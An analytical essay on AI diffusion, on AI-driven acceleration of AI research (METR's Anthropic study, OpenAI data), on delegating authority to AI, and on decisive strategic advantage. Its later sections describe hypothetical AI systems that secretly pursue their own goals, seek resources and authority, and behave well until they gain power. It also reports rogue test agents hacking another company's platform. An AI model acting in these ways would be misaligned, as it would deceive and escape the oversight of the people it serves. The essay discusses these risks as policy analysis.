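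Call centres should be among the first workplaces to show the effects of AI adoption, because the work happens entirely by phone and computer, employers already record and score it, and most mistakes do little harm. Revelio Labs estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. But the industry is still growing in the Philippines, one of the world's main call-centre countries. *The Straits Times* reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) that contact-centre and business-service firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their trade association.

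Some of the Philippine growth may come from companies moving work out of richer countries, which would cut employment there even without AI. AI may also help Filipino staff handle harder calls. Either way, a fall of about 5% in nearly three years is slow for an occupation that many people expected AI to take over first.

### Attackers as early adopters

Criminals seem to have adopted AI much faster than call centres have. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attacks were of familiar kinds, but faster, cheaper and more persistent than before.

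Attackers can adopt AI with very few of the complementary changes that slow adoption at a hospital or a bank. A failed attempt costs almost nothing, so an agent that fails 99 times in 100 can still be worth running. Attackers do not seek regulatory approval, accept liability or have customers to reassure. The infrastructure they need already exists, because victims' computers are online and earlier criminals have worked out how to collect ransoms.

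Reported attacks are an imperfect measure, since victims may blame AI for ordinary break-ins and investigators cannot always tell whether AI was used. But we would expect this contrast with call centres if adoption speed depends on complements, and a capability can therefore have serious effects within months while measured productivity hardly changes.

### Observations that would tell the two accounts apart

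The number of AI users and the small effect on output are weak evidence about whether AI will spread slowly or quickly. Both accounts predict that many people will try a cheap assistant right away, that firms will gain modestly from it, and that the economy will change little until AI can do whole jobs or firms have reorganized around it.

Knowing why firms come to use AI more would be more informative. If the main limit is how quickly organisations adapt, a firm's use should depend mostly on how long it has been learning and how much it has invested. If the limit is what the models can do, use should jump at all firms when a better model appears. There is some evidence for both so far. Experienced users apply AI to more of their work, but in early 2026 use also began growing faster among ChatGPT Enterprise customers, regardless of when they had signed up.

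Well-prepared firms have an advantage in adopting AI, and whether it lasts is another sign of how fast AI will spread. Firms would need much less preparation to use AI that could act as a drop-in worker, so those with weak software and few technical staff should begin to catch up. If large, well-organised firms were still far ahead several years after AI could do most office jobs, the case for slow diffusion would be much stronger.

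The share of working hours that AI assists may eventually show most clearly whether AI is spreading as slowly as earlier technologies. It rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in eighteen months. It will take about 30 years to reach half of all hours if it keeps adding the same number of points each year, much like electricity in factories, but about seven if it keeps growing by the same proportion. The two projections are still close in mid-2028, at 9% and 11%, and a survey could not easily tell them apart until 2030, when they reach 12% and 20%. A national average would also miss very heavy use in a few organisations, such as the firms that already spend more on AI than on a typical salary.

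## AI companies as their own first adopters

The AI Futures Project thinks that AI companies, governments and armed forces could change the balance of power on their own. If so, heavy use of AI in a few such organisations would matter more than any national average.

### Which of these organisations adopt quickly

AI companies avoid most of the causes of delay. They already have the engineers and chips, need nobody's permission, and see a new model's failures before anyone else.

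The evidence about governments and armed forces is weaker. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. But officials may use chatbots often without changing how their ministry makes decisions, and $800 million is less than a thousandth of the department's annual budget.

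Anthropic has argued that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding disputes this in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He found that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Anthropic's "weeks" came from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies now develop and test weapons faster. Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there. A hacking unit can probably adopt AI as fast as a criminal gang can, but a whole army cannot. The case for very fast adoption is therefore strongest for the AI companies.

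### The feedback loop

The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use AI above all to improve AI. If each round of this recursive self-improvement takes less time than the last, progress could keep accelerating until AI far surpasses people, an outcome often called an intelligence explosion. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), some economic models predict that many years of progress at the current rate could happen in months.

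A simple model shows when the rounds get shorter. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If ideas get harder to find, *r* is low. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

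2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

which is less than 1, so that progress accelerates, only if *r* is greater than 1.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose the speed of research depends equally on researchers and on chips for experiments, and the company gets no more chips. Doubling the number of researchers then makes research only √2 times as fast, and the factor becomes 2<sup>1/*r* − ½</sup>. Progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 2. The table shows how many months each of the first four doublings takes if the first takes six.

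| *r* | Chips do not limit research | A fixed number of chips limits research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17 |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 6, 17, 48, 136 |

Researchers' estimates of *r* for several kinds of software fall on both sides of 1, so theory alone cannot settle whether the loop would accelerate or fade. The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic, because AI companies buy more chips every year and more efficient software lets them run more experiments on each chip. But some ideas work only at the largest scale, and testing those becomes more expensive as models grow.

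The model also assumes that AI does all the work. The loop can still run while people do some of the work, but by Amdahl's law the loop stays slow until AI does nearly all of it.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on AI's effect on AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

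The main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

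Mowshowitz points out that a single jump, with no change in the rate of progress, can explain the data from Anthropic's public models. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included, so outsiders could easily have missed it.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, but thinks that other factors contributed in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR reports that Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

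Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a report published in August, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The two estimates are not independent, since METR worked from Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

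A lasting doubling of the pace would be a very large gain but not an intelligence explosion, which would require the speedup to keep growing. One year of data cannot show whether it will. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other parts.

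### How much faster the researchers must be working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. If software contributed two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

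Better software requires both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments does not increase, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that speed takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times as much labour.

Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that each researcher now gets about ten days' work done in a day. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

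The result is very sensitive to METR's figure, because the second step squares the result of the first and so magnifies any error in it. If software supplied half of the old growth, and we leave out the allowance for ideas getting harder to find, an overall ratio of 1.9 implies 7.8 times as much labour. A ratio of 1.4 implies only 3.2 times as much, 1.1 implies 1.4 times, and 2.9 implies 23 times.

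The staff's own estimates add little support. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, partly because METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it, but believed AI had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models do speed such programmers up, but by then the trial had become unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

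Other evidence also counts against a tenfold speed-up. Researchers would have to do all the work that AI cannot do in a tenth of the time they used to need for everything. But METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. The true speed-up is therefore probably well below tenfold. If so, either progress has accelerated by less than a factor of two or labour matters more to research than Cotra assumes.

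### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published more detailed data than Anthropic, but most of it measures how much its staff use AI rather than how much faster their research goes. In September it reported that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000 worth. The Rundown AI explains that OpenAI valued this use at its public prices, which may be far above its own costs. By November some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth a day, according to Udinmwen.

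The best-known figure is that agents do 3.1 days' work for every day a human researcher works. Kahn (2026) presents it in roughly those words in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. OpenAI calculated it by adding up its agents' running time and dividing by eight hours, so an agent that spends a night on a hopeless idea counts as more than a day's work.

龙 reports in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展* that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August 2026, in data that go back to January 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew a lot over that period, so agents cannot account for the whole increase. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

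OpenAI's data are most useful for showing which tasks resist automation. Between January and August, agents' output grew most in writing code, in technical help and review, and in starting and monitoring experiments. Very little of that output was decisions about what to work on or whether to continue. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It also says the overall pace of progress will probably not rise as fast as its measures of activity. It expects researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks hardest to automate, and says these may become the new bottleneck.

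### Building a product with no hand-written code

Ding uses an experiment at OpenAI to argue that even AI companies have to reorganise before they gain much from AI. Three engineers set out to build a software product without writing any of the code. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", the poor code their agents left. Their main job changed from programming to designing the agents' working environment and building feedback loops to monitor them. Ding asks readers to imagine spreading such changes across a whole economy or army.

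The experiment supports the view that AI agents need complementary investment. A bank that gave its programmers the same agents but changed nothing else would probably gain less than it expected.

But the experiment also shows how quickly an AI company can make that investment. The engineers worked out a new way to organise their work within months, and OpenAI estimated that the product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. The engineers later had agents do most of the cleanup. A software team can reorganise in a week and undo the change if it fails, whereas the owner of an electrified factory often needed a new building to try a new layout.

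Ding's argument is therefore much stronger for the rest of the economy than for AI companies. He grants that AI could differ from earlier general-purpose technologies, especially if recursive self-improvement speeds up both its development and its spread.

### Limits inside and outside the companies

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research will bring proportionally more progress, because AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. Thousands of copies of the same model might crowd around the same ideas even more than people do. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen but sees little sign of it in the recent pace of AI research.

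Narayanan and Kapoor also expect automation to increase gradually, with no sudden moment when self-improvement begins. This is less of a disagreement than it seems, because the AI Futures Project's model has no such moment either, and exponential growth can be extremely fast even though it is gradual at every point.

The main argument that AI will spread slowly rests on outside limits, such as clinical trials and laws. These limits do not prevent an AI company from trying a better training method on its own chips, so the argument does not rule out very fast progress inside the companies, even if the rest of the economy benefits slowly. The AI Futures Project answers that superintelligent AI could remove outside limits too, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That might shorten the wait for a permit, but it would not make a slow disease progress any faster in a trial.

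Skill in AI research may also not carry over to work that needs contact with the world. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work harder to verify. Designing excellent training methods does not teach an AI how voters will react to a tax or why a particular factory keeps breaking down.

The AI Futures Project regards knowledge of society as a skill like any other. Some people learn a great deal about society from history books and conversation, and AI that learned as efficiently could draw on the few hundred million conversations ChatGPT has every day. This is a good reply where the relevant experience is already recorded, but it is weaker for questions that nobody can answer without trying something new, such as how a rival's air defences respond to an unfamiliar weapon. So if the loop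 accelerates, its first large effects will probably come in software, mathematics and computer security, where an AI can test its ideas on a computer.

### How soon experts expect it

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion differ by more than a decade. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

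The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his timeline for superintelligence in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics.

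Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His median date for full automation was 2040. Ding thinks AI may take ten years or more to make a real difference to national power, and notes that people in the field have been saying since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away.

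Some of these forecasts are about different events. A company could automate its own research in 2028, as OpenAI hopes, and the rest of the economy could still take until 2040, as Erdil expects. Patel and Erdil disagree more directly, because Patel expects the best AI to surpass experts in every field soon after it surpasses AI researchers.

METR's result surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's estimate is right, the dates in forecasts that assumed such a small effect are too late.

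The companies could also decide to slow the loop. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the same month that he hoped for a slowdown. But a company that slows down alone risks being overtaken, and both companies were still accelerating their research in October.

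## AI as an actor with goals rather than a tool

Amodei and Pachocki, in calling for a slowdown, assume that people decide how fast AI develops. Diffusion theory similarly assumes that people, firms and governments decide how fast a technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor make this assumption explicit in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". But AI that could plan and negotiate might be able to spread without anyone choosing to adopt it.

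A strategic actor, such as a company or an army, is a system that forms plans, anticipates how others will respond, and gathers resources to pursue its goals. It need not be conscious, and its goals may come from its owner.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to order supplies, and its main supplier refuses to deliver until next month. An automated ordering tool reports that the order has failed. A drop-in worker tries the other approved suppliers, as its instructions say, and then asks a manager what to do. A strategic actor works out that the supplier is short of cash, offers to pay early, borrows stock from another hospital, and asks the board for a bigger budget so it never again depends on one company. Good human managers do all of this, so there is no sharp line between a worker and an actor. But an actor treats other people's decisions, including decisions about its own authority, as things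 it can influence.

Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that digital systems could replace people wholesale if they combined autonomy, generality and intelligence at the level of the most capable people. Aguirre describes the systems of the time as narrow, in need of constant oversight, or able to work alone only within a limited scope. The agents of late 2026 come closer to this combination because they can work for hours on many kinds of task, but they still fail often and people still set their priorities.

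Strategic actors also promoted earlier technologies. Detroit Edison, for example, lent out motors because it wanted to sell electricity. But it had to hire engineers and salesmen, whereas an AI system could do its own selling.

### How an actor could shorten the wait

Steven Byrnes suggests that an AI actor could found companies instead of waiting for an employer. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to use every interface available to a remote worker. Such a system could run most of an online business, but it could not legally head one. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. This rule would do little to hinder a design studio, since one person could serve as nominal director of hundreds of companies. It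 would hinder a bank more, because regulators examine the people in charge before granting a licence. Earning customers' trust would also take time.

An AI with goals could also try to persuade the officials and customers whose decisions hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interest. The AI Futures Project replies that some people are far more persuasive than others, and sees no reason to think the best of them have reached the limit. This disagreement has limited relevance to the spread of AI, because adopting AI is often in a person's interest. For example, an overworked official saves time by letting AI draft permits. But persuasion does little to shorten a legally required public consultation, and opponents can use AI to argue the other side.

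An AI system without a body can pay people to do physical work. Amodei suggested in 2024 that AI systems might lead research projects and give orders to the people working on them, as Mills (2026) recalls in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. An AI manager could also keep builders from having to wait for parts or instructions. But concrete still takes time to set, cells in a laboratory dish take time to divide, and a country has a limited number of electricians. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI faces more barriers in industry than in office work, especially where industry needs robots and rebuilt factories, but it expects AI to help overcome them.

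Unlike Byrnes's immigrant, an AI actor could be many copies working together. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, which they define as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. If that growth lasted ten years, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today. Even if spending on chips stopped growing, the cost of a given AI task would fall to about a quarter each year, so a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years.

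However, copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once. Adding copies also doesn't help when they are all waiting for the same outsider. For example, ten thousand AI lawyers working on one case would not get the judge's ruling any sooner than one would.

An AI that acts on goals would add initiative to the skills of a drop-in worker. It could remove much of the delay before people notice a technology, believe in it and organise its use. It would speed adoption least where most of the time goes into construction, experiments and building a long safety record.

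### Two countries with the same system

How much of this initiative an AI can use depends on what people allow it to do. Suppose two countries of the same size and wealth use the same very capable AI system to decide applications to build houses, factories and power lines. The first country treats the system as a tool, and an official must approve every decision. The second puts it in charge of the planning agency, with a budget, the power to hire and a duty to report to parliament once a year.

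Two hypothetical countries each receive 4,000 planning applications a week and have 100 officials, who work 40 hours each. Without AI, an official needs eight hours to decide an application, so each country decides 500 a week. In the first country, an AI prepares each decision and an official takes two hours to check it, so the country decides 2,000 a week. In the second, the AI decides all 4,000.

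Both countries have the same system, so the difference between 2,000 and 4,000 comes entirely from the authority that people granted it. The rise from 500 to 2,000 comes from the AI. But the two effects do not simply add up, because the benefit of granting authority depends on how good the system is. A poor system in charge of the agency would also decide 4,000 applications a week, and would approve many buildings in the wrong places.

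The first country could also close most of the gap without giving up control. If officials approved only the 400 largest or most disputed applications, this would take 800 of their 4,000 working hours. They could spend the rest checking a sample of 1,600 smaller decisions after the AI had made them. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of auditing and monitoring over human approval of every step, which is less restrictive than the first country's original rule.

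Neither arrangement changes what happens after approval. If builders can start only 1,500 projects a week, both countries build at the same rate, and the second just has a longer list of approved projects. The second country would pull ahead only if its AI used its budget and hiring power to train more builders or redesign how they work. The first country's AI could draw up the same plan, but somebody would have to ask for it and act on it.

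AI may also gain authority over the years without anyone deciding to give it any. If officials in the first country find that the AI is right 99 times in 100, they will probably stop reading its decisions carefully, and the AI will in effect do the country's planning, even though humans still formally approve it. The AI Futures Project cites press reports that the American government may have based its 2025 tariffs on a chatbot's suggestion, because four popular models recommended a similar method. The government denies this. If the reports were true, a chatbot would have shaped trade policy without any authority or goal of its own. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of the decisions now made by an executive like Apple's Tim Cook.

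Delegating authority to AI is a form of adoption, but the usual statistics would largely miss it. A country that puts an AI in charge of a government agency may buy no more software than a country whose officials use AI as an assistant. A survey of how many working hours AI assists might even show less AI use in the country that delegates, because an agency that no longer employs officials has no working hours to count. Delegation can also be much faster than rebuilding a factory around electric motors, because a minister can put an AI in charge of an agency by signing an order. At first another order can reverse it, but that becomes harder once the officials who knew how to do the work have left.

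### Intelligence and power

The two countries have equally intelligent systems with very unequal power, and Narayanan and Kapoor think what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. Among individuals, too, greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater power, and a foolish king may have much more power than a brilliant adviser whom nobody consults.

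Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two steps by which people might lose control of AI. More capable systems would first have to gain power, then use it in ways that people could not stop. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that powerful AI has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable, but think societies can keep it from gaining power. Societies could, for example, give each system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it when it passes a safety limit.

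Withholding power from AI is harder on computer networks, where a skilled system can gain access that nobody granted it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in July hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, another company's platform where developers share AI models. The agents did not gain any authority that a court, a bank or a civil servant would recognise, so the incident counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view much more in computer security than in government.

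The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they would hold against much more capable systems.

A different reply is that competition will push people to grant the power anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person has to approve every action, either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. They also write that letting AI complete larger tasks from beginning to end is an "ever-present temptation." But they expect markets and regulators to punish companies that give in too early. Their example is driverless cars, where Waymo was careful and did well, while the less careful Cruise and Uber had to give up.

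Waymo's success is good evidence that competition can reward safety. It does not show that competition rewards keeping people in charge of each decision, because Waymo succeeded by safely delegating the driving to cars with nobody at the wheel. The example also depends on accidents that everyone can see and on a regulator that can revoke a licence, and rival states have no such regulator above them.

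Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, although the pressure to delegate to AI is probably strongest there. According to Mills, Amodei said in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. By this reasoning, one country's decision to delegate depends on what it expects another to do, and each could end up giving AI more authority than either wanted. A country might still refuse if it thought the weapons were too unreliable to help.

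### The dispute of November 2026

The people who build AI disagree about how much authority it should have. In November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue, as many people do about driverless cars, that once AI has been shown to save more lives than human judgment does, keeping people in control causes avoidable deaths. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions over to AI, but he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

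Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Amodei answered that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

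The people closest to the technology disagree about what society *should* hand over to AI, which is fairly good evidence that delegation is still a choice. Their disagreement would be pointless if AI's abilities alone settled the matter. Some of them, however, think the outcome is settled. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company said rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this belief the "silent consensus" and rejects it. He argues that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment and loss of human control than it has. He admits he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI begin to beat companies run by people.

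The public statements deserve some caution, because all these companies sell systems that take over more and more work. Amodei accused rivals of talking about human control without changing much about what they build, and Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. Amodei's own distinction is also hard to apply, because the AI that runs the second country's planning agency both completes a task from beginning to end and governs. A society could therefore hand over much of its government one task at a time without ever voting on whether to do so.

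### An actor that does not share its owner's goals

Competition gives a country a reason to delegate to an AI only if the AI pursues that country's goals. Suppose the second country's planning system secretly favours sites for data centres that would run more copies of itself. It would still decide 4,000 applications a week, and by that measure the country would seem well ahead. But the extra permits would serve the AI's goal rather than the country's.

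In a later paper, *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create*, Aguirre argues that a tool gives power to its owner, but that AI on the current path would increasingly take power for itself as it becomes more intelligent, general and, above all, autonomous. The AI Futures Project compares the problem to espionage. An intelligence agency needs good computer security, but it also has to make sure its own officers are not working for the enemy, and a disloyal officer does more damage the more able and senior he is. The combination of capability and authority that made the second country's agency so fast would also make a disloyal AI system more dangerous.

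Nobody has shown that future systems will have such goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are evidence that AI can do serious things its developer did not want, but not that it has lasting aims of its own. Testing cannot easily rule out the risk, because an actor that anticipates how people will respond has a reason to behave well until it holds enough authority. If a system with different goals gained a decisive strategic advantage, the AI would hold that advantage rather than the country that built it.

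## When holding the most advanced AI would be decisive

A country can lead in AI for years without gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of that advantage, a superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Most leads give far less power than that. A commercial lead lasts until customers switch, and AI customers switch often. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites data showing that the most popular model in the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. A technical lead, meaning that rivals can't yet do something, is decisive only if its holder can use it to leave them unable to resist.

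Even sole possession of a powerful new weapon may not be decisive. The United States used the atomic bomb three weeks after first testing it in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Sam Roggeveen argues in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that being first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that coming second or third made much less difference in the Cold War. America's monopoly did not let it dominate the Soviet Union, because the United States had only a few dozen bombs by 1948, another war would have been long and costly, and American leaders did not want one.

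Today's leader in AI would face rivals that already have nuclear weapons. Even if it became far richer than they are, it might still be unable to coerce them unless its AI could also prevent them from retaliating. Graylin, a technology executive writing for the Asia Society, thinks a lead in AI could disappear within weeks or months unless its holder launched an all-out first strike, and that the response to such a strike would devastate both sides.

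### Matching time and conversion time

The fourth premise of the case for slow diffusion is that a lead in frontier AI erodes before the leader can turn it into power. Whether it does depends on how long rivals take to match a capability (*M* months) and how long the leader takes to turn that capability into power (*C* months). If *M* is greater than *C*, the leader has *M* − *C* months in which it holds the new power and its rivals lack even the capability.

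With a 12-month lead, if conversion takes 3 months, the leader has nine months left before its rivals catch up. If conversion takes 10 years, it has none, because it is only a tenth of the way through when they catch up. The table shows the months left in other cases.

| Frontier lead | Conversion in 1 month | Conversion in 3 months | Conversion in 1 year | Conversion in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
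| 4 months | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 months | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 11 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 months | 23 | 21 | 12 | 0 |

If a country leads its rival by a year and both need ten years to convert the capability, the leader finishes a year earlier. But if the rival needs only eight years, it finishes first, which is why Ding emphasizes the capacity for diffusion so strongly. If the leader needs only three months, a rival a year behind can't overtake it by converting faster, even if the rival could convert the capability overnight.

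Conversion time also varies by use. A hacking unit might need weeks, an army years and a national economy decades, so the same frontier lead could be very valuable in one field and nearly worthless in another. A nine-month window is decisive only if the leader can use it to gain a lasting advantage, such as by disabling its rivals' weapons or growing too large for them to catch.

### How fast the leader would have to grow

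Growing that large would be very hard. To double its output relative to its rivals' in *t* years, a country must multiply the ratio between them by 2<sup>1/*t*</sup> each year. For 18 months the factor is 2<sup>1/1.5</sup>, or about 1.59, so if the rivals grow by 3% a year, the country must grow by about 63%. Even the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues has growth of only 15%.

Doubling its output relative to its rivals would not let the leader dominate them either. The American economy is already much larger than China's at market exchange rates, yet the United States cannot dictate to China. To gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, the leader would need several such doublings in a row, and its rivals would have to fail to copy it throughout.

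### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought, a research organisation, describes how this might happen. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output. Growth could then get faster as the economy gets bigger. In Forethought's simplest model a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that its output at time *t* is

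*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is its output at the start and *k* is a constant. Suppose one economy is twice as large as another, and they begin by growing at 2% and 1% a year. The larger one is three times as large after 25 years, six times after 40 and 51 times after 49. If both had kept growing at the same constant rate, it would have stayed twice as large. The formula makes output infinite in year 50, so it can describe only the early part of such a boom.

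Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with, which the United States and its allies together already produce. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that level on its own, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American economy is now a third the size of all the others combined, and if that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would produce about 73% of the world's output. However, an eightfold rise spread over a century requires a growth advantage of only about 2% a year.

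Forethought is less sure how a leader could stop others from copying it. American AI would be most profitable where it could direct factories and skilled workers, and most of those are abroad. If it taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion, even though it would lose income from the blocked sales. It thinks the most likely case is a coalition of the United States and its allies acting against authoritarian countries.

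A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets will be easier to keep once AI does the research, because no human researchers will be left to leak them. This is plausible for training methods, but much less so for robots and chips, which a rival can buy and take apart.

Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models the contest between a leader and a follower in more detail. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gap then shrinks as the follower copies and invests, or widens because the leader's AI improves with use and its extra income buys more hardware. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions.

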